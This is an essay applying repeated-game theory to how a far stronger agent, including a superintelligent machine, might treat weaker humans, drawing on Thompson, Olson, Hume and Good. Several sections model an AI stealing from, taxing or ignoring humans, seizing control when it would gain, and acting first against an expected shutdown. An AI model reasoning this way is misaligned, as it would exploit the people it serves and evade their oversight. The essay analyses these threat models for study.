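# How a far more capable agent might treat repeated interactions with weaker players

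## Repeated games between unequal players

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In a repeated game, the same players face the same basic choice, called the stage game, many times, so each can respond to what the other did before. Most of the theory assumes players of roughly equal power. The question of how a far more capable player would treat weaker ones comes up for rulers and their subjects, for dominant firms, in theology for a god and its creatures, and lately for superintelligent machines and the people who build them.

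### The prisoner's dilemma

Theorists most often use the prisoner's dilemma as the stage game. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, at the same time and without consulting each other. The table gives the stronger player's payoff first.

| | Weaker player cooperates | Weaker player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Stronger player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

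Each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. So two players who each reason correctly get 1 apiece, when they could have had 3 by both cooperating. Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium of the single game, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing its own choice alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who in 1950 had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners, each tempted to testify against the other.

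The numbers stand for everything a player cares about, including any concern for the other side. People tend to forget this because they feel some sympathy for the second prisoner. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008) removes the sympathy by pitting humanity, with billions of lives at stake, against a machine that values only paperclips and stands to gain or lose two or three of them. A stronger player that cared enough about the weaker one would not get a payoff of 5 from exploiting it, and would face no dilemma. The two players' numbers don't have to be on the same scale. The dilemma depends only on how each player ranks its own outcomes, so the stakes can be far larger for one than for the other.

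### Patience and punishment

Players have no reason to cooperate in a single round. Repetition can give them one, because a player who defects now may lose by it in later rounds. How much that matters depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much future payoffs count. If δ is 0.9, a payoff in the next round is worth nine tenths of the same payoff now. The same arithmetic applies if δ is instead the probability that there will be a next round. At 0.9, the players can then expect ten rounds in all.

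Two simple strategies show how punishment works. A player using tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The strategy became famous when it won two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, though it came only fourteenth of fifty in a close replication about 25 years later. A strategy's success depends on which other strategies it meets. A player using grim trigger, which is harsher, cooperates until the other player defects once and then defects forever.

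Suppose the weaker player uses grim trigger. If the stronger player always cooperates, it gets 3 in every round, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ) once later rounds are discounted. If it defects now, it gets 5 once and then 1 in every round after that, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and so

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

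The numerator is what the stronger player gains by defecting once, and the denominator is the difference between the payoff for defecting and the payoff under punishment. At exactly one half, both plans are worth 6. Delaying defection does not help, since the stronger player faces the same comparison after any number of cooperative rounds.

The threshold depends on the payoffs, and the two players may not be equally patient. Maor's (2010) master's thesis at Tel Aviv University, *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors*, starts from the rule that a pair of grim-trigger strategies is an equilibrium only if each player's discount factor is high enough, so one player's patience cannot make up for the other's impatience.

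Experiments with people support part of this. Dal Bó and Fréchette found in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* that where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, it fell to low levels as subjects gained experience. Above the threshold, lasting cooperation between self-interested players becomes possible, but the threshold is a poor guide to how often they will achieve it. *Facing the Grim Truth*, a study in which people played against computer opponents, notes that a significant share of subjects choose to always defect even in games where grim trigger could have sustained cooperation.

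### When the punishment is weak

The calculation so far gave the weaker player a real weapon, since its refusal to cooperate cut the stronger player from 3 to 1. A far more capable player might not fall so far. It might do most of the work itself, or find a replacement, or simply take part of what the weaker player used to give. If it still gets some amount Q in each round after its defection, the condition becomes

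δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − Q).

| Stronger player's payoff per round after defecting (Q) | Discount factor needed | Expected number of rounds this implies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 2.5 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 2.9 | 0.95 | 21 |
| 3 or more | none is enough | none is enough |

When the stronger player's payoff from mutual defection is 2.5, cooperation can still last, but the stronger player has to be much more patient. At 3, punishment leaves it no worse off than cooperation, and it keeps the one-off gain from defecting, so no amount of patience can sustain cooperation. Above 3, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because the stronger player prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation and only the weaker player is worse off when cooperation breaks down.

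A bigger temptation to defect makes cooperation harder to sustain, but not impossible. If the punishment payoff stays at 1 and the prize for defecting rises from 5 to 101, the threshold rises to 98/100, which is demanding but still below 1. A sufficiently patient player can resist any finite prize, provided that punishment would leave it worse off than cooperating. Without that condition, no amount of patience is enough. A stronger player's ability to gain by defecting is therefore less of a threat to lasting cooperation than its ability to do without the weaker player afterwards.

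Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019), in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, reached a similar result in a different game. Their players receive an endowment each round and decide how much to put into a common pot. A productivity factor multiplies each contribution, and the players share the proceeds equally. Hauser and colleagues proved that full cooperation is possible only if grim trigger is an equilibrium, and never when one player receives too much of the total endowment.

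Under their condition, two players with equal endowments who both have a productivity of 1.6 can sustain cooperation with a discount factor of only 0.25. If one player holds three quarters of the wealth, that player needs a discount factor of 0.75, because it gives up a lot and gets little back from its partner. Once its share passes four fifths, no discount factor is high enough. The poorer player's threshold falls as its own share shrinks, so it would still be willing to cooperate, but its contribution is too small for the threat of withholding it to keep the richer player cooperating.

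Unequal endowments can make cooperation easier to sustain than an equal split if the more productive player gets the larger share. With productivities of 1.9 and 1.3, a three-to-one split in favour of the more productive player lowers the discount factor required for cooperation from about 0.37 under an equal split to 0.23. If the three-to-one split is reversed, no discount factor is enough to sustain cooperation. Hauser and colleagues tested these arrangements online with about two hundred pairs of people. Contributions were high when wealth and productivity were aligned and broke down quickly when they were not. Cooperation depends on whether the weaker player keeps enough leverage over the stronger one, which a crude comparison of their resources may not show.

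### Security levels and the folk theorem

A player's security level is the payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the other player does. In the original dilemma it is 1, because a player who always defects never gets less than that.

In some games a player can raise its security level by using a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose the weaker player hides a jewel in one of two boxes and keeps it if the stronger player opens the wrong one. If the stronger player can predict which box the weaker player will choose, it finds the jewel every time. But if the weaker player chooses by tossing a fair coin, it keeps the jewel half the time, even if the stronger player knows about the coin.

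Security levels limit what repetition can achieve. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a strong version of a result that had long circulated among theorists. If two players are patient enough, then for any pair of average payoffs that the stage game can produce and that gives both more than their security levels, some equilibrium of the endlessly repeated game yields exactly those payoffs. In the equilibrium the proof constructs, the players follow an agreed pattern of moves. If one departs from it, both switch to the moves that hold the other's payoff down the most, for a set number of rounds long enough to cancel the gain from departing, and then return to the pattern. A player that shirks its part in the punishment restarts it, so both have reason to carry out the threat.

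Many of the patterns that can last in this way are very lopsided. Suppose the weaker player cooperates in every round while the stronger one defects in every third round. The stronger player averages about 3.67 and the weaker one 2. The weaker player has good reason to resent this, but it would get only 1 by refusing to cooperate, so it goes along if it is patient enough. The stronger player could defect in just under two thirds of rounds, averaging nearly 4.33, and the weaker player would still do better by cooperating than by refusing. If the stronger player could first cut what the weaker player gets from refusing, say from 1 to 0.2, it could defect in almost fourteen rounds out of fifteen.

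No equilibrium, at any level of patience, gives a player less than its security level. This is the only firm protection the theorem offers the weaker player, and it is weak if that player's security level is low. The theorem is much less useful for forecasting, because fair cooperation and permanent exploitation can both be equilibria of the same game between the same two players. Fudenberg and Maskin later conceded that the theory "does not make sharp predictions" (quoted in Dal Bó and Fréchette).

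### When the players know which round is last

These results depend on the game having no known last round. Suppose instead that both players know they will meet exactly ten times. In round ten there is no future cooperation to protect, so both defect, as they would in a single game. In round nine each knows that the other will defect in round ten whatever happens now, so no threat or promise about round ten is credible, and both defect in round nine too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Each player collects 10 over the whole game instead of the 30 it could have had if both had cooperated. This method of solving a game from its last round to its first is called backward induction. Economists find the same unravelling in the chain-store game, where an established firm faces one would-be rival after another.

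The argument can work without a fixed final round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an extension by Neal Becker and Ann Cudd in which the players know in advance how the chance of continuing will change, and that chance eventually drops and stays low. The players can then work out the stage at which the threat of future punishment no longer deters defection. They will certainly defect at that stage, and cooperation unravels backward from there. A foreseeable date on which the weaker player loses its power to punish should have the same effect, even if the two go on meeting for centuries.

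In long games of known length, people tend to cooperate until the last few rounds, contrary to what backward induction predicts. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) pooled earlier experiments with one of their own and found that the details of the game significantly affected how much people cooperated at the start. Under backward induction, those details should make no difference.

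Theorists have offered several explanations for why players cooperate in repeated games with a known end. Players may not care about small differences in their totals, or they may be unable to calculate that far ahead. Neither explanation fits a far more capable player very well. David Kreps and colleagues worked out a third in 1982. If one player thinks there is even a small chance that the other is committed to tit for tat, both can benefit from cooperating until near the end. A stronger player that calculated perfectly could exploit this doubt by cooperating for as long as the weaker player remained unsure whether it was committed to tit for tat.

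### Four kinds of advantage

One player can be far more capable than another in several ways. In *Superior Beings: If They Exist, How Would We Know?* (2007), the political scientist Steven Brams used game theory to ask how a god would play against a human, taking omniscience, omnipotence, immortality and incomprehensibility one at a time. Weaker forms of these attributes are four advantages that a stronger player may have: it can predict the other player, it is immune to punishment, it lasts longer, and it is hard to understand. A player may have some of these advantages without the others. For example, a forecasting program might predict its owners very well, but anyone with access to its plug could still shut it down.

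A player that can predict the other's move is much like one that moves second. In a single prisoner's dilemma this changes nothing, since defecting is the better reply to either move. *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players* (Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin, 1990) suggests that it can matter a great deal over many rounds. In one of its models, a long-lived player meets a succession of opponents who each play once. If both sides move at the same time, the opponents defect because they won't play again, and the long-lived player defects too. If the opponent moves first, cooperation can last, because the long-lived player can punish defection immediately and wants later opponents to cooperate. Reliable prediction would allow the same immediate response even when the moves were simultaneous, so it could make cooperation possible where it otherwise wasn't, provided the weaker player knew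 that its move was foreseeable.

The table of thresholds above covers immunity to punishment. This advantage raises Q without changing the weaker player's incentives, and it harms cooperation more directly than the other three advantages do.

Lasting longer is a more ambiguous advantage. If the discount factor reflects the chance of meeting again, both players share it, so an immortal agent has no extra reason to be patient with a mortal, since their dealings end when the mortal dies. When players do differ in patience, they can trade earlier payoffs for later ones. Agranov, Kim and Yariv (2024), in *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, observed this in laboratory coordination games. When the difference in patience was large, the impatient players took the higher payoffs first and the patient ones received them from then on. But Lehrer and Pauzner (1999), in *Repeated Games with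 Differential Time Preferences*, proved that many such trades cannot be sustained in equilibrium however patient the players are, even when both would gain. Patience also makes a player vulnerable to threats. *Evolution of Impatience* points out that threats of later retaliation can push a patient player into acts that do it no good, but have no effect on a player who cares nothing for the future.

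The last advantage, being hard to understand, affects what the weaker player believes. A later paper with the same title as Maor's thesis, *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (2014), gives a simple case in which cooperation requires each player to have a discount factor of at least one third, and neither knows the other's. A player that is patient enough but thinks the other probably isn't does better to defect in the first round. A stronger player that is hard to understand could therefore lose the weaker player's cooperation even though it wanted to cooperate. In other games being hard to understand helps, and Brams argues that a superior being may have good reason to hide its choices by acting arbitrarily.

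### The ways a stronger player might play

The simplest course is for the stronger player to cooperate indefinitely. In finite-horizon play, it cooperates only until a final round, which may be fixed in advance or may come whenever it decides it no longer needs the weaker player.

A far more capable agent may keep the relationship going and take most of the proceeds, as a ruler does by taxing what its subjects produce. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, an extortion strategy rewards the other player for cooperating while securing a fixed larger share of the gains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* lists a version that keeps the user's gain, relative to the mutual-defection payoff, at twice the opponent's. Taking a share this way makes sense only if the interaction will continue. In the one-shot model of *Some economics of artificial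 superintelligence* (2025), taxing people is always worse for the machine than stealing from them.

A stronger player with little to gain from a weaker one may ignore it, or remove it if it is in the way. In one case of the same model, people produce only enough to live on, and the machine leaves them alone because what they produce is too little to be worth taking.

Finally, the stronger player may be capricious, behaving in ways the weaker player cannot predict, whether or not this serves a purpose. Or it may be perverse, harming the weaker player even when this brings no material gain or leaves the stronger player worse off.

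## A stronger player that lives off what the weaker one produces

A stronger player that wants what a weaker one makes can pay for it, seize all of it, or take part of it year after year. Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, compares these options in *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, which he revised in June 2026. His stronger player is a machine with a goal such as making as many paperclips as possible. It gives no weight to human welfare, and it needs zinc, which humans own. Thompson analyzes four games, each meant to leave the humans in a worse position than the one before.

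### Humans who can punish, and humans who can only leave

In the first game, the machine moves first and either buys zinc at the market price or steals it. If it steals, the humans either let the theft go or punish it, at some loss to themselves, by taking the zinc back and imposing something like a fine or a cap on the machine's electricity. The machine prefers unpunished theft to trade, and trade to punished theft. The humans like trade best. Once a theft has happened, they punish it only if they would lose less by punishing it than they lost to the theft. The machine therefore trades if it expects theft to be punished, and steals otherwise.

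If the humans lose 5 by punishing, they will punish a theft that takes 8 from them and put up with one that takes 3. Thompson accepts this, and compares it to societies tolerating some crime because perfect enforcement would be too expensive. But a machine that could choose the size of its thefts could keep each one just small enough to go unpunished. Humans who expected a long series of thefts like this would have reason to punish the first few at a loss, but a game with only one theft leaves this out.

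The humans in Thompson's model also never strike first. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) lets the humans either trust the machine or shut it down in advance, while the machine can either stay peaceful or seize control. Trust and peace can be an equilibrium if the machine would lose by seizing control. If it would gain by doing so, the humans do better to shut it down, and a machine that expects a shutdown has even more reason to act first.

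In the second game the machine is too strong to punish, but equally strong rivals control the neighbouring areas. The game now repeats without end. In each period the machine can trade, steal, or skim, which means taking little enough that the humans stay. The humans see what it did and can respond by doing nothing, trying a punishment that won't work, or moving part of their zinc production to a rival's territory. The machine gets S from stealing, T from skimming, s in each period after the humans have moved, and E from trading, with S > T > s > E. The humans do best under trade and second best under skimming, and they would rather live under a rival than stay and lose everything.

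The humans play grim trigger, meaning they leave for good if the machine ever steals. If the machine is patient, it only skims, and the humans stay. Otherwise it steals and they leave. Their threat to leave is credible only because the rival machine would take less, perhaps because it wants less zinc or is more benevolent. If the machines colluded, the humans would gain nothing by moving.

Thompson ranks the machine's payoff from buying below even what it can take after the humans leave, so a machine that humans cannot punish never trades with them.

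### Trapped humans

In the third game the humans cannot leave and have no moves. Each year the machine can trade, steal or tax. A tax leaves people enough zinc that making more is still worthwhile. After a theft they make much less, because they expect to lose it, and the machine takes what there is. The payoffs keep the same order, but T is now the yearly tax and s is the yearly take after a theft.

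Taxing forever is worth T/(1 − δ), where δ is the machine's discount factor, and stealing is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Taxing is therefore at least as good when

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

The same condition determines whether the machine skims or steals in the second game, and it has the same form as the threshold for cooperation against grim trigger. But the trapped humans produce less because people who expect to lose everything have little reason to work, not because they are carrying out a threat.

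If the first haul is 10, the tax is 4 and the yearly take after a theft is 1, the threshold is 6/9, or about 0.67. The table shows what each plan is worth at three levels of patience, and what happens if the take after a theft is 5 instead.

| Discount factor | Taxing (T = 4) | Stealing, if s = 1 | Stealing, if s = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 11 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 19 | 55 |
| 0.99 | 400 | 109 | 505 |

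When s is 5, stealing is the better choice at every discount factor, because the machine collects more than the tax every year. Thompson rules this case out by assuming that T is larger than s, so his result depends on that assumption as much as on the machine's patience.

The taxing machine's behaviour is managed extraction, though from outside it might seem to be cooperating. It leaves people the means to work and takes a steady share of what they produce, holding back only as far as that increases its own takings. It gives them nothing in return, and Thompson describes the tax as a kind of theft. The machine never trades with the trapped humans because it gains more by taxing them. Thompson applies the same reasoning to slavery. A patient machine that owned people would give them food, healthcare and education wherever that raised the value of their output. By the same logic, it would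 withhold anything that didn't raise that value.

The table's first row shows why Thompson thinks short-sighted machines are more dangerous. At a discount factor of 0.5, the machine steals even when theft ruins its later income. He therefore warns that building AI systems with short-term preferences may backfire. Researchers who favour such systems expect them to be less likely to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson's game begins later, when the machine is already beyond punishment and the humans have nowhere to go, and a short-sighted machine may be less likely to reach that position. A designer would have to weigh the smaller chance of a takeover against the worse treatment that would follow one.

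### Roving and stationary bandits

The third game comes from the economist Mancur Olson. His *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) begins with a puzzle about China in the 1920s, when warlords ruled much of the country. One warlord, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed people heavily but also used his army against bandits, and defeated a large roving band led by a man known as White Wolf. Most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the bandits, although he robbed them continuously and the bandits came only now and then.

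Olson explained that a roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, so people in his path stop producing much. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out will collect from the same people next year, so he gains by taking only part of their income, protecting them, and paying for public goods that increase what he can tax. Olson called this stake in what his subjects produce an encompassing interest. He compared such a ruler to a rancher who waters and guards his cattle, not to a wolf hunting elk.

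Olson's arithmetic shows the limits of the rancher's interest in his cattle. The ruler raises taxes until any further rise would bring in less money. If that point comes at a tax rate of one third, the last dollar he collects lowers national income by three dollars, so he breaks even while his subjects become three dollars poorer. He will also spend a dollar on public goods only if it raises national income by at least three dollars, because he receives only a third of the increase. He won't provide the many things that cost a dollar and bring in two, though his subjects would gladly have them. Thompson's third game requires only that the tax leave people willing to work, but Olson's reasoning suggests that the machine would set it at whatever level brought in the most.

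All of this assumes that the ruler expects to stay in power. A ruler who cares only about the coming year gains by seizing anything worth more than a year's tax on it, and Olson concluded that a ruler with no stake in future output becomes a roving bandit again. Subjects therefore have good reason to want their king to live long. Thompson expects a superintelligent machine to be patient, since it has no natural lifespan and people or the machine itself can back it up. But it could still lose power. Olson's autocrats could take a short view because they lacked an heir or because someone might overthrow them. A machine that expected a rival or a newer system to displace it would have the same reason to take everything now, however long it could run.

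Thompson adds that the machine might do even better by binding itself to a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share, because people who trusted the limit would produce more. Olson thought subjects could never fully trust such a promise from an autocrat, because no court or other power could enforce it.

There is also a historical objection to Olson's argument. In Marginal Revolution's *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen welcomed Thompson's paper as a serious model of a kind that people worried about AI had mostly failed to produce. But he had never been fully convinced by Olson. In Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), he points out that much of the argument treats the settled bandit as something like a profit-maximiser, and that Stalin and Mao were settled bandits too. A machine built to accumulate resources might fit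 Olson's model better than either of them did, but the model gives no reassurance about a machine with other goals.

### Paying bandits in advance

In Thompson's fourth game, the machine has only one chance to take anything, so it has no future income to protect. The humans move first, producing either a large surplus of zinc or only enough for themselves. The machine then steals from them, trades with them or ignores them. Its payoff is highest if it steals a surplus, lower if it trades, lower still if it ignores the humans, and lowest if it steals the little they keep to live on.

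If the humans produce a surplus, the machine steals it. If they produce only enough for subsistence, theft isn't worth the energy and attention, but the machine can still offer to pay now for zinc that the humans will make later. Suppose the zinc is worth 4 to the machine on delivery, and it can get at most 3 by ignoring the humans. It pays in advance if its discount factor for the delay is at least 3/4. A less patient machine leaves them alone at subsistence. If the machine pays, the humans deliver, because otherwise it would recover the debt by taking what little they have.

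Thompson adapted this game from real dealings between armed traders and villagers. In *Trading with Bandits*, Leeson (2007) used reports by about twenty European travellers to study these dealings in west central Africa in the second half of the nineteenth century. Caravans of middlemen, most often seventy or eighty people, went inland for ivory, beeswax and wild rubber. They controlled the supply of guns and could rob most of the villages they visited. Refusing to deal with a violent caravan would not have helped the villagers, because they couldn't stop it from coming back.

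So the villagers kept little in stock and asked for payment first. They gathered rubber and hunted elephants for ivory only after a trader had handed over his goods. Traders complained of waiting months or years for what they had bought. But trade still took place on a large scale. By the end of the century, legitimate exports from the interior through Angola alone were worth close to $4 million a year.

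The arrangement is less certain to work against a machine that could use force at delivery. The machine could gain by taking back its payment, though not by seizing zinc it had already paid for. Leeson's villagers mostly avoided this by accepting alcohol, cloth and tobacco, which they soon used up. Payment in equipment would be less safe. The humans would also need the whole price in advance, because the machine would have no reason to pay a final instalment once the zinc existed.

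The stores people live on are a bigger problem. Thompson's game ends when the humans deliver. Suppose instead that the machine, having already come to collect, could also take their remaining stores with little extra trouble. The humans would then lose those stores whether they delivered or not, so they would have no reason to deliver, and a machine that foresaw this would not pay them in the first place. The caravans had a reason to take only what they were owed. They often came back for further instalments of a debt, and as Leeson explains, a trader wanted his debtors alive and wanted other caravans to leave them alone. A machine that collects only once has no such reason. Thompson's conclusion that cooperation does not require repeated dealings therefore holds only if the machine can do nothing more after delivery, or if the remaining stores are not worth the trouble of taking even when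 it is already there.

The humans' payoffs in this game are also surprisingly good, although Thompson presents it as the bleakest of the four. When the machine is patient enough, the humans receive the same payoff from trade as they did when they could punish theft. They do better than the trapped humans of the third game because they can choose how much to produce. Trapped people would also have something to bargain with if they could refuse to make more than they needed. The price could still be low. Leeson notes that a caravan with no competitors could have paid villagers barely more than they would have had without trading. Some villagers did hold out for high prices, because they had plenty of dealings with the coast and already owned all the cloth they wanted.

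Credit worked only for goods that did not exist yet. Travellers rarely mention it in the first half of the nineteenth century, when slaves were a more important part of the trade, but they mention it often after Angola's slave trade became illegal in 1836 and slavery itself in 1858. Villagers could leave rubber uncollected, but they and their cattle were already there to be seized. Villages whose wealth was in slaves and livestock demanded a tribute before trading. Patient caravans paid it, which helped cover the villages' losses to impatient caravans that refused and plundered. Land and sunlight also already exist, so humans cannot keep them from a stronger player by refusing to produce them.

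### Whether human output stays worth having

All these games assume that the machine wants what humans make. Thompson thinks it would because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour the machine can make 100 kilograms of zinc or 1,000 chips, while a person can make one kilogram or one chip. The machine gives up ten chips for each kilogram of zinc it makes, while the person gives up only one. If the machine trades the person five chips for each kilogram, it gives up half as many chips as it would by making the zinc itself, and the person gets five chips an hour instead of one.

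Several writers have applied this to human work. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* argues that it makes sense to leave the context-dependent parts of a radiologist's job to the doctor, because the computing power needed for them could diagnose thousands of other scans instead. *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that people are far from perfect substitutes for AI systems and will grow more productive by specialising and trading with them. It also assumes that humans will control the wealth that automation creates, whereas Thompson's machine takes that control away from them.

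Comparative advantage determines who should do which task but not what anyone gets paid, as *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out and Econlib concedes. In the example above, the machine would never pay a person more than ten chips an hour, because above that price it would do better to make the zinc itself. Suppose the land and energy needed to keep one person alive for an hour would let the machine make thirty chips. The person still has a comparative advantage in zinc, and trade is still better for both than leaving each other alone. But the machine does better still by taking the land, and the person could not pay thirty chips in rent out of wages of ten.

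Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument in 2024, in an essay on why a superintelligence that doesn't care about people would not spare the Earth a little sunlight. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes his main comparisons. The theory of comparative advantage does not rule out sending horses to the glue factory once there are cars, and Native Americans' labour was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than their land. Yudkowsky thought it would be odd if humans could use a given amount of sunlight to produce more of what a superintelligence values than the superintelligence could.

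*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* agrees with the conclusion but corrects the reasoning. The theory compares trading with being left alone, so it applies only to those who own themselves and are free to refuse. Horses never traded with their owners and could not opt out. A conqueror who can force people to work still has reason to assign the work efficiently, but what the workers get depends on what the conqueror wants. One reader replied that America's horses were not wiped out. By that reader's figures, their numbers fell from about 20 million in 1912 to 4.5 million in 1959, and have since recovered to about 6.65 million, largely because people enjoy riding them. That protection depends on the stronger player's tastes rather than the weaker one's usefulness.

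If the land has better uses, patience also stops protecting the weaker player. In Thompson's formula, s is whatever the machine collects each year after a theft, and it doesn't have to come from human work. If the machine could make 5 a year by using the land itself, the last column of the table applies, and the advantage of stealing over taxing grows with patience, from 15 at a discount factor of 0.9 to 105 at 0.99. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* similarly concludes that a machine unsure whether it can win would risk a seizure at a lower chance of success if it had longer to enjoy the proceeds. People who already have guarantees against theft can expect the machine to trade with them, but comparative advantage does not provide those guarantees.

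The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) reaches a more hopeful view of wages in *We Won't be Missed* by assuming that such guarantees exist. He models an economy in which AI can do any job, given enough computing power, and the supply of computing power keeps growing. Wages stay positive because a person who does a job frees the computing power that AI would have used to do it, but they cannot exceed the value of that computing power. At his upper estimate for the human brain, all the people now alive can together perform fewer than 10²⁸ operations per second, while he cites an estimate that computing capacity could eventually reach 10⁵⁴. Labour's share of income therefore shrinks towards zero.

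In his model, workers as a group still earn at least as much as before if labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without AI and work as they did before. Like the theory of comparative advantage, this argument assumes that people are free to be left alone. It fails if land or energy is also scarce, because the zone would have to compete for them. Restrepo expects the damage to be limited, partly because AI would help to expand the supply of both, and partly because people own land as well as labour and would collect the higher rents. But an AI that could seize the land wouldn't pay those rents. So Restrepo and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether humans could keep their property, and less about the value of human work.

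Even with property rights intact, the humans in Restrepo's economy would have little leverage. He notes that today's economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working, but in the economy he describes nobody would miss them. Refusing to work, the only threat the humans have in Thompson's last game, would then be almost useless.

A weaker player is sometimes safe because it is useless to the stronger one. Olson observes that hunter-gatherers had little or no reason to keep slaves, because captives produced too little beyond their own needs to be worth guarding. Thompson likewise expects a self-sufficient machine to have little reason to steal from humans, though it might still ruin them by accident, for instance by polluting the places where they live. He answers that humans could pay it to stop if the terms did not cost too much to define and enforce, and that they would be willing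 to pay more to prevent greater harm.

How much the weaker players can offer the machine depends on what they have that it wants, no matter how great the harm. A self-sufficient machine has no use for their zinc or labour. If they had something it wanted, the machine could take it, unless it was something that only they could make and had not yet made.

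## Restraint that the weaker player cannot enforce

### Hume's powerless creatures

In his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined a species living among humans, rational but so much weaker in body and mind that it could never resist them or make them feel its resentment. He thought the "laws of humanity" would oblige humans to treat these creatures gently, but that humans would owe them no justice. The creatures would have no property rights and would keep their belongings only as long as humans allowed it.

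On Hume's view of justice, people respect one another's property because they all do better under a general practice of respecting it. A group that can take whatever it likes without suffering for it gains nothing from the practice, so it has no reason to adopt it. The corresponding case in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is one where punishment leaves the stronger player no worse off than cooperation does. Hume describes the relationship between such a group and a weaker one in terms that sound social, such as obedience and possession, but as *Hume on Resentment* points out, he refuses to call it a society, because a society requires some degree of equality.

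Hume also cited a real case, that of Europeans in the Americas, who had been "tempted to imagine" that they stood in this relation to the native peoples and had thrown off the restraints of justice and even of humanity. His wording suggests that the gap was smaller than the Europeans supposed. A player that would gain from having no obligations has a motive to overrate its superiority.

Later philosophers have treated Hume's conclusion as a problem for any theory in which justice is a set of rules for mutual benefit. In *Strategic Justice* (2018), Peter Vanderschraaf uses "vulnerable" for people who cannot contribute to what a society produces together, such as infants and people severely disabled from birth. He argues that a theory that gives them none of the benefits of justice is not a theory of justice, and he counts Hume's as one such theory.

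The economist Robert Sugden replies that Hume was explaining where moral feelings come from, and that duties of humanity can be as strict as duties of justice. Hume thought that a father must look after his children and that a rich man must share what he doesn't need with the destitute. British law at the time required every parish to support its poor. *Hume and mutual advantage* (2012) goes further, arguing that reading Hume as a theorist of mutual advantage gives him the kind of theory he most wanted to refute. Under either defence, Hume's creatures may have a strong moral claim. But the duty of humanity comes from sympathy, which Hume could assume in people but a stronger player of another kind might lack.

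Sugden and Vanderschraaf also discuss a game in which self-interest alone can protect the vulnerable. In each round one worker, picked at random, falls sick, and the others choose whether to pay into a collection. A worker who fails to make a payment he owes loses his good standing and gets no help if he falls sick before making another payment he owes. Vanderschraaf adds workers who fall sick as often as the rest but can never pay. If the group always counts them as in good standing, anyone who refuses to help them risks going without help himself.

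Suppose there are ten workers, and each payment costs the payer 1 and is worth 2 to the recipient. If all ten can pay, the arrangement can last when the discount factor is at least 0.53. If one of them can never pay, the threshold rises only to 0.59. The other nine could also agree to leave the tenth out, which would save each of them about one payment every ten rounds, and that arrangement can last too. Vanderschraaf accepts this result, and on his account the rules of justice may protect the vulnerable but don't have to.

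The tenth worker is safe only because the other nine need one another. But a player far stronger than everyone around it has no equals whose help it could lose, so only something even stronger could put outside pressure on it.

### Good's rule and its payoff

The statistician I. J. Good proposed a "Meta-Golden Rule", under which we should treat our inferiors as we would like our superiors to treat us. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge recalled the rule in 1993 while considering how superhuman machines might treat people. He thought it was a wonderful idea, but said that most of his friends didn't believe it because its game-theoretic payoff is so hard to state.

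Good (1980), in *The Chief Entities*, gave reasons to think that humanity has superiors. He guessed that at least a tenth of advanced civilisations form a planetary government and at least a tenth of those take care of their resources, so about one in a hundred survives. He thought the galaxy had probably produced thousands of millions of civilisations, nearly all of them millions of years before ours. He had little doubt that some of the survivors had been watching the Earth since people began to use radio. In his view, they would stay hidden until humans built an ultraintelligent machine, when they would have to show themselves before humanity became a nuisance. Good expected fear of retaliation to govern humanity's own conduct in space more than ethics would, at least for a long time.

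All these figures are guesses. Good also took humanity's survival as strong evidence for a peaceful union of civilisations, but an empty galaxy would explain it just as well.

The payoff that Vinge found hard to state can be built from Good's picture. A stronger player can't be sure that nothing stronger exists. If it ever meets such an agent, its own treatment may depend on how it has treated those below it. Let p be the chance that it will one day face a stronger judge, and L what it would lose if the judge treated it badly. Let d be the amount by which sparing the weak lowers the chance of bad treatment, and c the cost of sparing them. Mercy is then worthwhile when

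p × d × L > c.

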